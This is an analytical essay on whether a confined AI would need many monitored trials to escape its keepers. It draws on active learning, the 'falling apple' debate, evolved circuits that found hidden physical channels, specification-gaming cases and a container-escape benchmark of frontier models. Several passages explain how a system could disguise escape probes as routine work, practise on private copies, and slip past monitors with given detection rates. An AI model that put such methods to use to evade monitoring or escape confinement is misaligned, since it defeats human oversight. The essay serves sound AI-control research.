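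Suppose the best theory on the list is wrong in a fraction η of cases, and the learner wants an error rate within ε of that. According to *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008), the learner may need on the order of η²/ε² tests, multiplied by a measure of the list's complexity. If η is 10% and ε is 1%, η²/ε² is 100. Halving ε quadruples the number of tests, whereas for the threshold it adds only one.

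An unforeseen channel can meet the first condition, because the system's list of theories need not have the same gaps as its keepers' list. Bob's employer forgot about the laptop, but Bob has worked in other offices and knows that companies leave old machines logged in. He needs only the general idea of a forgotten device, not a theory about this particular laptop. A language model trained on much of the internet has read about more kinds of failure than any one engineer, so it probably meets the condition whenever the channel is a new instance of a known kind. Physics textbooks describe even the kind of effect that lets transistors act as a radio.

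The condition fails if the channel depends on an effect that nobody has described, or on a detail that nobody recorded, such as a fault in one particular chip. It can also hold without being much use. For example, somebody in the building has almost certainly misconfigured something, but knowing this barely helps the system work out where to look.

A system that has found the right theory may still be unable to confirm it. Blum's *Towards the Design of an Automated Physicist* models the discovery of physical laws as a game between two programs. One represents the world, and the other feeds it inputs, records the outputs and how long they took, and tries to settle on a model that is right for every input. Blum points out that even when the second program has settled on a correct model, it cannot in general confirm this, since an input it hasn't tried might give a result the model doesn't predict.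 The first real use of a channel is therefore still a test, however good the reasoning behind it.

Keepers have more control over the second condition. They can answer every forbidden action with the same bare refusal and have a machine generate every secret. They can also make responses unreliable. The *Active Learning* survey notes that plain binary search works badly with even a little noise. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, the chance that 20 answers are all right is only 12%. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer raises this to 84%, but that requires 100 tests, and the monitor from the start of this section would miss all of them only 37% of the time.

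These measures work even on channels the keepers have never thought of, because they make every search more like guessing. However, a system that writes software relies on error messages to correct its mistakes, so withholding them also makes its work worse.

### A few frames of a falling apple

A reasoner can also learn from observation alone, and Yudkowsky believes that a superintelligence would learn vastly more this way than people do. He argued this in a 2008 short story, *That Alien Message*. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to change brightness one at a time, once a second, timed so that the changes reach Earth in order. They stop after 4,194,304 changes, about a month and a half later. People work out that the sequence is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and when a second picture comes ten years later, they start to deduce the physics of that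 space.

Eventually they conclude that slower, less intelligent beings are running them as a simulation. They learn those beings' psychology, talk them into granting internet access, hack into their computers, and get a stranger to mix the contents of some vials, which assemble into tiny machines. All this takes about three days by the beings' clocks.

Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein came nowhere near using the evidence of his senses efficiently. He claims that a Bayesian superintelligence, one that updates its beliefs by the exact rules of probability, would be considering general relativity by the third webcam frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. It might guess the theory from a single frame of a bent blade of grass.

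He accepts that a single bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Watching can therefore do no better per bit than ideal halving, but a confined system can watch millions of bits without using any of its budget.

The people in the story do more than watch to escape. They talk to their keepers and study the replies, explore the network, and read the aliens' scientific papers, which record experiments others have done. They succeed because they think so much faster than their keepers and disguise what they are doing. They also decide not to probe the simulation for bugs, in case they accidentally shut themselves down. The story illustrates the failure of premise 4, that keepers would notice in time, at least as well as the failure of premise 2.

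titotal (2023), in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, examined the claim about the apple. titotal, a computational physicist, took it to mean that a superintelligence with no other information would give Newton's theory of gravity a high probability after three frames, and general relativity a decent one after a frame of apple and a frame of grass. Two frames might well reveal a solid object turning in three dimensions, and three might reveal that it accelerates. After that, the returns diminish quickly, since the 21st frame adds almost nothing to the first 20.

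But the frames contain hardly any evidence about what causes the acceleration. In Newton's theory, masses attract each other, but two apples dropped side by side do not visibly move closer together as they fall. The attraction between them is billions of times weaker than the force of a gentle breeze. To measure a force this small, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a specially built balance and a housing to keep out the wind.

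Other explanations fit the video just as well. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull on everything with a constant force. To prefer Newton's explanation, the AI would have to suppose that an object out of shot is about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the video. General relativity would be even harder to infer, because physicists chose it over Newton's theory based on tiny effects such as a slow drift in the orbit of Mercury. titotal reveals at the end that both sample pictures came from computer graphics software that contained neither theory.

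One commenter replied that Newton's theory need not be the default, because a superintelligence that had spent lifetimes exploring curved geometry might find general relativity just as simple. titotal answered that general relativity seemed natural to Einstein because he already had the laws of electromagnetism and evidence about the speed of light, which three frames don't supply. The commenter agreed that this evidence mattered and declined to defend the three-frame claim. The claim is still defensible on a weaker reading, since Yudkowsky said only that the AI would be considering the theory. But if the AI is considering a vast number of theories and has only a few tries, having the right one among them is not much help.

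### Ideal induction and its price

Another defence appeals to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of learning from data. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data, gives a program of L bits a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ so that simpler explanations count for more, and discards any program whose output disagrees with what is observed. A commenter on titotal's post argued that people should judge a superintelligence by how close it could come to this ideal, rather than imagine a clever human doing a physics problem. The equations of general relativity or quantum theory would fit in less than a kilobyte of code, while an image can contain a couple of megabytes. By this count, one image contains far more data than is needed to identify the right laws.

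Part of the reply is that the program must contain more than the laws of physics. To reproduce a picture of an apple, it must also specify that there is a planet, an apple and a camera, and how the camera turns light into numbers. These extra parts take up far more space than the laws, so an ideal reasoner might prefer stranger laws with a simpler connection to the picture. The defender thought the rules connecting the laws to the picture could plausibly fit into a few megabytes, but nobody in the discussion worked it out.

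Other commenters brought up the amount of computing required. One of them cited an estimate by Yudkowsky that the laws of physics come to about 500 bits. There are roughly 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ programs of that length, and no computer can carry out the exact method, because there is no general way to tell which programs will ever produce an answer. Using the correct theory also takes a lot of computing. Storing the full quantum state of just 28 electrons, on a grid with ten points along each side, takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real machine would first find approximate theories that need less computing, and it would have trouble improving on them without experiments.

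The defender answered that a clever program could look for patterns such as symmetries and work out their consequences without simulating everything. This is a fair point, since physicists work this way, but it doesn't establish how much computing the search would take. The defender admitted to having described a way to estimate this without making the estimate.

The figure of 20 tests for a million theories also leaves out the computation required. As Angluin notes, keeping an explicit list of all the surviving theories is infeasible for most problems. A system that reduces experiments in this way needs more computation, and for many problems nobody knows how to keep that computation feasible. Heavy computation can also leave a trace, as Turchin pointed out about secret self-improvement.

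The apple thought experiment has limited relevance to confinement, because a real system has read the physics textbooks, and titotal grants that no actual AI would be as short of information as the one in the experiment. A comment about astronomy is more relevant. Astronomers can reason from starlight to detect a distant planet, estimate what its star is made of and guess at the planet's weather, but they cannot say where its islands are. General laws are compact and apply everywhere, so a good reasoner can bring them into the sandbox. Like the islands, the laptop in the stationery cupboard cannot be deduced from general laws, so Bob has to look, or find somebody who has already looked.

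### The 89 bits

Readers of Yudkowsky's story asked for a proof of concept, and *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* (SforSingularity, 2009) pointed to a program by Schmidt and Lipson at Cornell University. The program took measurements of the position and velocity of simple moving devices and found quantities that stay constant as the parts move, as energy does. SforSingularity thought a person working by hand would need years to find a formula for such a quantity in the raw data.

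The researchers had already reduced the scene to the few variables that mattered, chosen heavy parts and short runs so that air resistance had little effect, and told the program to look for constants. A commenter called SilasBarta compared this to giving a machine 89 of the 90 bits of the right hypothesis and then acting surprised when it finds the last one. Yudkowsky described the program as "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo" and agreed that it did not support his claim.

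He was right to decline it as evidence about learning from very little data, since being given the 89 bits would be cheating in such a demonstration. For confinement, though, it doesn't matter where the bits come from. If a system gets them from its training data or its sandbox's manual, it has only one bit left to find, and a single test may be enough to find a way out.

SforSingularity also mentioned Adam, a robot scientist built at Aberystwyth and Cambridge. Adam formed hypotheses about which genes in baker's yeast code for which enzymes, but it still had to run laboratory experiments to find out whether they were correct.

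### Working at the first attempt

Even with the right theory, a system has to build or do something that works. Most of the debate about this concerns a scenario in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, where an AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory and persuades someone to mix the proteins the laboratory sends back. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds more advanced machines.

Sokolsky (2022), in *Contra EY*, objects that the plan assumes the AI can skip the trial and error that human inventors need. The Wright brothers took four years to build a successful aeroplane, and mRNA vaccines took 36 years to go from the first synthetic versions to mass production. Lockheed designed and built a fighter plane in 143 days, but by then engineers had decades of flying to draw on. Sokolsky predicts that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people for its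 supplies. These timescales are a poor measure of how many experiments a better reasoner would need, because they include years of waiting for money, customers and cheaper production.

dankrad (2023), in *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance*, has a better argument, which turns on the parts. An experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time, because people have studied every chip on it in isolation and made it behave predictably. No such stock of parts exists for nanomachines. Physicists know the relevant laws, but nobody can simulate large systems from those laws in full detail, so engineers still depend on models that they have checked by experiment.

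dankrad also doubts that an AI could gather the data under cover of innocent research, since most of what it needs to know is specific to nanomachines and unrelated experiments wouldn't reveal it. If this is right, the AI needs trials, and the trials are of a recognisable kind.

The top reply, apparently by Yudkowsky, compares this to 2008, when sceptics told him they doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold. He had claimed only that it could do so for specially chosen proteins. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that was nowhere near superintelligent, later made good predictions for natural proteins in general. This precedent is a good reason to distrust confident claims that a problem can't be solved by calculation. It is weaker evidence that a machine could be designed without testing, because AlphaFold 2 predicts shapes, while a working machine needs many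 parts to interact correctly.

Small risks of failure also compound. If a plan has 20 steps and each has a 95% chance of working untested, the whole plan has a 36% chance of working. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that a designer can improve these odds by choosing parts that are easy to predict, adding safety margins, and starting several plans at once so that only one needs to succeed. People built bridges long before anyone could calculate the stresses in them. One commenter quoted a book by Eric Drexler, who developed the idea of molecular nanotechnology. The book explains that engineers still look up the strength of a grade of steel in a table. They don't need a new experiment, but somebody first had to measure that strength by pulling a sample until it broke.

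Being able to choose its channel helps a confined system a great deal, because it needs only one whose behaviour it can predict and can ignore the rest. Also, dankrad's argument about parts is weakest for software. A sandbox made of standard programs is much more like the circuit board than the nanomachine, since its parts have manuals and normally do the same thing every time. An escape that works on the first try is therefore much more plausible through software than through a new physical device.

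Hardly anyone has tried to replace these intuitions with estimates. Epoch AI's *the missing half of ai futurism debates* proposes estimating how long an advanced AI would take to develop a given technology, or what resources it would need, and says almost nobody is thinking about this.

A small workshop exercise shows how people can succeed on the first attempt without relying on thought alone. *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* (johnswentworth and Lorell, 2023) describes the task, which is to place a cup on the floor where a metal ball will land after rolling down a toy ramp and off a table. Participants may measure whatever they like and test parts of the route, but they get only one complete run. In the write-up, a dialogue based on several real attempts, Alison calculates the ball's speed from textbook physics and corrects for its spin. She has seen that the ramp bends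 but decides that this can't matter much, and the ball misses the cup completely.

Robert checks each part separately. He films a falling ball and finds that its fall matches the standard equations. Then he films the ball rolling down the ramp, has somebody stop it at the bottom, and measures its speed from the frames. At the last moment he moves the cup half an inch further out on a hunch. The ball hits the back of the cup and knocks it over, which counts as a success. One commenter felt this was close to cheating, because the ramp was the hard part and Robert had tested all of it. When the commenter asked whether anyone could succeed without testing the whole ramp, johnswentworth thought it seemed much harder.

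A confined system could prepare in the same way. It could time permitted operations, open files it is allowed to read, and run harmless programs to see how the sandbox handles them. Each of these probes may leave a line in the log, but they all look like ordinary work. The keepers would have recorded every step and might still think the system had escaped on its first attempt, because only the last step crossed a boundary.

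### Mathematics and the laboratory

AI can prove difficult theorems without physical experiments. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind program, is an early example. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Such proofs are strong evidence of what reasoning can do, but they don't show that a reasoner can manage with few trials. AlphaProof had practised on millions of problems beforehand, and it still needed up to three days for some of the Olympiad ones. A program that works in Lean can try a step, learn at once whether it is valid, and try another, as often as its computing time allows and without alerting anyone. A proof that is valid on one computer is valid on every other, so practising in private is as good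 as making the real attempt. A confined system would be in the same position only if it had a perfect copy of its sandbox, including whatever its keepers forgot about.

In biology, researchers have found new relatives of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes, by searching DNA databases with computers. These searches work because biologists have already sequenced the DNA. But biologists can rarely tell from the sequence alone what a newly found enzyme does in a cell, so they usually have to make the enzyme and observe it.

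Protein structure prediction lies between these cases. Biologists used to need laboratory work to find the shape of each new protein, but AlphaFold 2 made much of that work unnecessary. It learned from a large collection of shapes that laboratories had already measured, rather than calculating shapes from the laws of physics. In 2022 Sokolsky pointed out that it gave one fixed shape for each protein, although proteins move, and that it ignored the other molecules that attach to them. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also learned from measured examples, and it can predict the shapes of many proteins with these molecules attached. Past experiments can therefore replace many new ones, as long as the new cases are similar to those already measured.

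An AI's training data include a similar record of other people's experiments on software, such as manuals, bug reports and published attacks. Security researchers have also found flaws just by reading designs. Keepers who build a sandbox from widely used programs benefit from years of public testing, but the AI inside may already know the results. If they write their own programs, the record will help the AI much less and it will have to do more of the testing itself, but fewer people will have looked for the flaws before it does.

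## What evolved circuits and trained agents needed in order to find hidden channels

To prove that a program can find hidden channels, people usually cite machine searches that had no manuals, bug reports or published attacks to learn from. These searches varied a design, scored the result and kept what scored well. We know how many trials some of them took, so we can use those to test premise 2, that a confined system would need many trials.

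### A circuit that needed its unconnected parts

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes an experiment from the mid-1990s in which Thompson let an evolutionary algorithm design a circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can rewrite. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid. A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and which of its neighbours it took signals from.

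The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, ideally by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat, and many people thought the task was impossible.

The search began with 50 random strings. For each one, the computer reset the chip, loaded the string, and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The score measured the difference between the circuit's average output voltages for the two tones. The algorithm copied the best string into the next generation unchanged. It made the other 49 from parent strings, favouring those with high scores, usually by splicing two together and then flipping two or three bits.

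None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. The best one put out a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit was mostly copying its input to its output. By generation 2,800, only rapid glitches remained, and the last stray spikes disappeared at about generation 4,100. At 50 circuits per generation, that took about 205,000 trials on the physical chip. Thompson continued to generation 5,000, or 250,000 trials, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks.

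Thompson then tested which cells mattered by fixing their outputs at constant values and checking whether performance suffered. Only 32 cells were needed. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the shared power wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Nobody was trying to block such effects, but they are otherwise a good example of an unforeseen channel because the wiring diagram shows no such link.

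The circuit also depended on the particular silicon it evolved on. Chip designers intend transistors to be either fully on or fully off, and arrange circuits so that in-between states don't affect the result. The evolved circuit had no such restriction, so it could use delays and stray electrical effects that vary slightly from place to place and with temperature. It worked perfectly over the ten-degree range in which it had evolved, but made errors when Thompson heated the chip with a 60-watt bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening.

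When he loaded the best circuit onto a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. But another of the 50 final circuits came within 0.1% of a perfect score there. Another 100 generations, or about 5,000 trials, restored perfect performance.

This is evidence that unobserved trials can reduce the number needed on a monitored target. If the first region had been a private copy and the second a monitored target, the searcher would have needed at most 50 trials on the target to find a nearly perfect circuit, after 250,000 in private. A monitor that caught one failure in 100 would have missed all of the first 49 about 61% of the time. Two regions of one chip are probably more alike than two chips, so the example somewhat overstates the benefit of practice. However, Thompson also proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures, so that the result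 would work on any chip of that type. A system with several slightly different copies of its sandbox could practise in the same way.

### The evolved radio

In *The Evolved Radio*, Bird and Layzell describe Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. The target rate was 25,000 times a second. Oscillators normally get their timing from a capacitor, which stores charge and releases it gradually. Layzell supplied no capacitors, only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches that could connect them in any combination.

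At first he rewarded only oscillation, which did not work because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate. To get the search started, he then also rewarded a strong output, even if it was just noise. Of 20 runs, 10 produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

Some circuits, however, scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, and these signals stayed steady enough during each two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and an open switch supplied the very high resistance the receiver needed.

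Bird and Layzell do not give the number of trials. By their timings, it took about eight milliseconds to set the switches, let the circuit settle and measure it, so the equipment could in principle have tested a million circuits in a little over two hours.

Arbital's example of a chess computer whose circuits act as a radio to reach a nearby wireless network goes further than this experiment, in which the evolved circuit received signals but did not send any. Received signals change a circuit's own output, so a search can score a receiver straight away. A search for a transmitter would get no score unless something outside replied, because the transmitter's effect is elsewhere. The experiment is therefore better evidence that signals can leak into a system than that a system could find a way to send them out.

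### What a simulation leaves out

Bird and Layzell argue that it is practically impossible for a simulation to produce anything like the radio. A programmer who simulates a circuit has to specify how each outside influence affects each part. Including every influence would take too much computing, so the programmer includes only those that seem relevant. A search inside the simulation can use only these influences. Somebody simulating an oscillator would have no reason to include the computers on the other side of the room.

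Their laboratory results gave some support to this. The researchers simulated the evolved oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuits, but the simulations did not oscillate. In earlier experiments, some circuits had stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope, the instrument used to observe them, because they were using it as a path to ground. A simulation that represented the oscilloscope as a resistance did work, but the researchers already knew to include it.

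The argument covers only influences that the programmer leaves out of a simulation, and some surprises come from combining parts that are all present. If the argument applied to every hidden channel, a confined system could not practise in a simulation it built itself and would need the real target or a physical copy, which would support the reply considerably.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including one from the physicist Mario Krenn. Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual experiments from standard optical equipment and calculated what each would do. He wanted complex forms of entanglement, a quantum link between particles. He had written the rules for every part himself, and he worked out that the parts he had allowed could produce at most nine dimensions of entanglement. A week later, the program had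 found an arrangement that produced ten. It used a technique much like one from a famous experiment of the early 1990s, which Krenn did not know about.

Most software flaws resemble Krenn's case more than the radio, because a program's behaviour follows from its code and the machine it runs on. A copy of the software also contains every mistake its programmers didn't notice. Bird and Layzell's argument is therefore a good reason to think that an AI could not find an unknown physical effect in private, but it is much less reassuring about software.

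Practising on an imitation of an environment is less useful than practising on a copy, because the imitation can contain errors. Dharna and colleagues also describe how Ha and Schmidhuber trained a program to play the video game Doom inside a neural network's imitation of it. The program found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting and made fireballs disappear as they formed. This exploited errors in the imitation and would have failed in the real game. A confined system that practised on an imitation based on guesses about its sandbox could make the same mistake, and would find out only when a probe failed in the real sandbox, where its overseers could see it.

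### Hundreds of millions of games, or almost none

Trained agents can need far more trials than Thompson's circuit did. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes two teams of agents that learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world of boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them. Neither team earned anything for moving objects or exploring.

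After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build shelters. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. The hiders then began locking the ramps away. By 380 million games, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing from the ramp onto the box, and riding the box to the shelter. This "box surfing" was possible because the simulator let agents push themselves whether or not they were touching the ground. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had predicted chasing and fort-building but not box surfing. OpenAI wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies.

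The total is about 1,850 times Thompson's, but most of those games did not go towards finding the flaw. The agents had to learn the game from scratch, and the seekers had little use for box surfing until the hiders locked the ramps away. A person who already knew how to play might have found the flaw by standing on a box and trying to walk.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), an earlier collection that Dharna and colleagues set out to extend, describes a case at the other extreme. In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving a controller for the cable that stops an aircraft as it lands on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect scores almost immediately. The controllers braked so hard that the calculated force became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded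 no strain on the aircraft or the pilot.

Feldt's case is a counterexample to premise 1, that past discoveries of unforeseen channels needed many trials. Any violent enough setting could trigger the error, so random variation soon produced one. The number of trials a blind search needs depends on the share of possible actions that open the channel, and that share may be unrelated to how surprising people find the channel.

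Whether a search finds a hidden channel also depends on what guides it. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that had to find a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeons of the computer game NetHack. One set of agents succeeded in 40% of games without leaving the first level. They killed and ate a yellow mould, which made them hallucinate, and waited until a nearby monster looked like the Oracle. The scoring program accepted this as success.

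Earlier training methods had not found the trick in the same game. The new method rewarded agents for whatever a language model judged to look like progress, and its developers suspected that this made the agents explore more deeply. Nobody measured how many trials it saved, but the case suggests that outside knowledge can help a searcher find an exploit without knowing what to look for.

### Failures that cost nothing

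All these searches had advantages that a confined system would probably lack. One was graded feedback. In earlier experiments, Thompson scored circuits only on whether their output was above or below the voltage that separates a digital 1 from a 0, and those experiments failed. Layzell's search also failed until he gave credit for something short of oscillation. With graded scores, 205,000 trials were enough to find a working circuit among roughly 10⁵⁴² possible strings. A sandbox that returns the same refusal for every forbidden action gives the kind of ungraded feedback both men used in their failed first attempts.

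A failure also didn't prevent further attempts. Thompson's computer reset the chip before every trial, and no configuration string could damage the hardware. A lost game of hide-and-seek led to another game. A failed escape attempt by a monitored AI could have much worse consequences, because it might crash the program the AI relies on or prompt its keepers to close the channel.

Finally, nobody was trying to stop the searches. Thompson worked on a different project while his ran. The hide-and-seek teams had opponents that adapted, but losing to them never ended the training. If keepers had been watching, they might have detected a search after any failure. The table gives the chance of detection per failure, assumed constant, at which each search would have had even odds of finishing undetected.

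| Search | Trials | Detection chance per failure that gives even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson's final 50 circuits, tried in a new region of the chip | Up to 50 | 1 in 70 |
| The same circuits, evolved to perfection in the new region | About 5,000 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Thompson's circuit, from a random start | About 205,000 | 1 in 300,000 |
| Box surfing in hide-and-seek | 380 million | 1 in 550 million |

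Even a poor monitor would probably stop the last two searches if it could see every trial, but the first could get past a fairly good monitor because nearly all the work had already happened elsewhere.

Lehman and colleagues describe a partial exception to the lack of an opponent. Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms and wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system tested the mutant in isolation and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and organisms that stopped replicating when given those inputs passed it.

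Ofria then varied the inputs so that the test matched normal conditions. Organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. One that did so half the time had an even chance of passing. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates down each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

A search with no understanding can therefore get past a monitor. But Ofria's filter deleted one organism at a time and left the rest of the population running, so the search continued after each detection. If he had shut down the whole population the first time a mutant failed the test, the search would have ended.

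### Could anyone have worked it out from the design?

Thompson's 205,000 trials were enough for a search with no understanding of electronics. This doesn't establish a minimum for a system that can reason, and even another blind algorithm might have needed fewer trials. To support premise 2, these experiments would have to show that nobody could have predicted the channels from the design alone.

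In the software cases, somebody could probably have found the flaws beforehand. The rule that made box surfing possible was in the simulator, and a programmer checking Feldt's code for possible overflows could have found the error without running it. Lehman and colleagues cite a well-known result that nobody can predict the outcome of many programs without running them, but a system with a copy of the program can run it in private.

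They also warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was. That warning applies to my claim about Feldt's code too. Still, the developers' surprise is weak evidence that prediction was impossible. They were trying to build a working game or simulator and had little reason to search it for ways to cheat.

The hardware cases support premise 2 better, although people did foresee the general kind of effect. In *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995) expected evolved circuits to use time delays, stray capacitance and cross-talk (signals leaking between neighbouring parts). They had already seen a simpler version of this in a simulation of 100 logic gates, each with its own random delay. About 1,200 trials produced a circuit whose output was some 4,500 times slower than the best random circuit's. When they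 gave the gates new random delays, the evolved circuit did no better than a random one.

Knowing the general kind of effect would not have been enough to design the tone circuit, because a chip's design documents do not record the exact delays and couplings of an individual chip. Thompson also pointed out that designing such a circuit on paper would require solving equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon together, which he considered impractical. Bird and Layzell had trouble explaining how their oscillators worked even after they had the finished circuits. Replacing the transistors with supposedly identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. These circuits were not obvious even in hindsight, so they are better evidence than the surprise of a game's developers.

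A reasoner would therefore have had to take measurements, though perhaps not very many. Thompson's corner of the chip had 100 cells and 180 pairs of adjacent cells, so measuring each cell and each pair once would take 280 tests. More may be needed, because the couplings may change with temperature and with how the cells are set, and the reasoner would still have to solve the equations. But even 100 times as many tests would be far fewer than 205,000, and each could look like a routine hardware check. Nobody appears to have tried this.

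A confined AI would also have less control over its hardware than these searches had. Thompson's algorithm could rewire the chip for every trial. A program on an ordinary processor can only choose which instructions to run, so the AI could use a stray electrical effect only if its instructions produced it. Engineers also use a clock to keep such effects from changing the results.

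## Tests of AI agents in deliberately weakened sandboxes

Thompson's algorithm and the hide-and-seek agents began with no knowledge of their surroundings. An AI agent built on a language model has been trained on much of the published writing about computer security, so it might escape a sandbox in far fewer trials. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports how often such agents succeed. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, built SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 sandboxes, and planted a known weakness in each.

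### Eighteen planted weaknesses

Each sandbox is a container, which separates a program from the rest of the computer but shares the core of the computer's operating system. The researchers put every container inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escaped the container was still confined. To succeed, the agent had to read a line of text from a file on the virtual machine. It could run commands, usually with full control of the container, and it had an internet connection but no search tool. The researchers told it to escape but not which weakness to use.

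A security expert rated the tasks from 1, for obvious mistakes in the settings, to 5, for flaws that an experienced professional would need an hour or two to exploit. Each model had five runs at each task. The first nine models could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the short chunks of text that a language model reads and writes) per run, and newer models tested later could use up to 100 million. The table gives the share of runs that ended in escape for six of the stronger models.

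| Model | Tokens per run | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 93% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% |
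| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% |

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and announced Mythos Preview less than five months later. Mythos Preview solved every task in at least one of its five runs. Some of its gain over Opus 4.5 may come from its budget, which was 40 times larger.

Each tenfold increase in the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. This is an average over very different weaknesses, and Marchand and colleagues warn that a model that fails to find a weakness with 100,000 tokens may still be able to find it. Keepers who test a sandbox briefly and see no escape therefore learn little about what the same model would do with more time. Extra attempts are also cheap, as many of the original runs cost about a dollar each.

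On some tasks, nearly all the successful runs used a similar number of tokens, as if the agent had to do a fixed amount of work. On others the number varied widely, which suggests that luck played a larger part. Making many short attempts helps an agent much more when success depends on luck than when the task requires a fixed amount of work.

### Counting the tries

Most successful runs in the original experiment took fewer than 25 messages. If that count includes the computer's replies, as message counts in transcripts normally do, that is about a dozen commands. A monitor with a 1% chance of catching each command would miss all twelve 89% of the time. With a 10% chance, it would still miss all twelve 28% of the time. Premise 2, that a confined system would need many trials, looks false for weaknesses like these.

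But most of these escapes were easy. About five in six of the original nine models' successes came from the two lowest difficulty levels, where a professional would need less than half an hour to escape. Harder searches could take much longer, and more than a tenth of the successful runs by Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 went past 100 messages. The monitor that catches one command in ten would miss every command in a run of 50 only about 0.5% of the time.

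The number of messages is also a rough measure of the number of probes, because one command may only list files while another may run a script that makes many attempts. In one run, a single command could try up to 12 combinations of user name and password.

One successful run by Opus 4.5, on a level 3 task, took 47 commands. The agent examined its container, tried a few routes that the system blocked, and then noticed that the container had a permission associated with a well-known attack. Its first program to carry out the attack failed, but the error messages helped it work out what was missing, and a corrected version worked. A monitor that recognised the first version could have stopped the agent before it got out, and error messages without detail would have made the corrected version harder to write.

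The models also differed in persistence. GPT-5.2 gave up before using its budget in 92% of its failed runs, often after 20 or 30 commands, and sometimes claimed the task was impossible. Opus 4.5 never gave up. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of runs, well below the older GPT-5, so a low score may partly reflect giving up early. DeepSeek-R1 submitted an average of 21 wrong answers per run and 94 in one of them. The test allowed a million answers, so these mistakes carried no penalty, but a monitor who saw them would have had ample warning.

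### What a hint is worth

Marchand and colleagues repeated the tasks with GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, but told the models which weakness was present, to separate finding a weakness from exploiting it. With budgets below 100,000 tokens, the hint made both models succeed much sooner. This suggests that early in a run, the main difficulty is finding the weakness.

With larger budgets, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. The researchers suggest that GPT-5 learned useful things about its surroundings while exploring, and that the hint may have narrowed its search too soon. Even with the hint, which identified the weakness to use, Opus 4.5 still failed some hard tasks.

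A confined system may be able to collect such hints for itself, even though nobody would give it one. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Although the institute had taken steps to hide where the agent was, it identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

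None of this information enabled the agent to escape. But AISI publishes much of its sandboxing software, so an agent that is familiar with that software and knows it is in an AISI sandbox may be able to guess how the sandbox works.

### Recalling a flaw and discovering one

An agent recalls a flaw when it recognises one that people have already described, and discovers a flaw when it finds one that nobody has described. A locksmith can open a familiar lock with a method from a manual, but whoever first worked out that method probably needed several failed attempts. Recall should need fewer trials because somebody else has already done the experiments.

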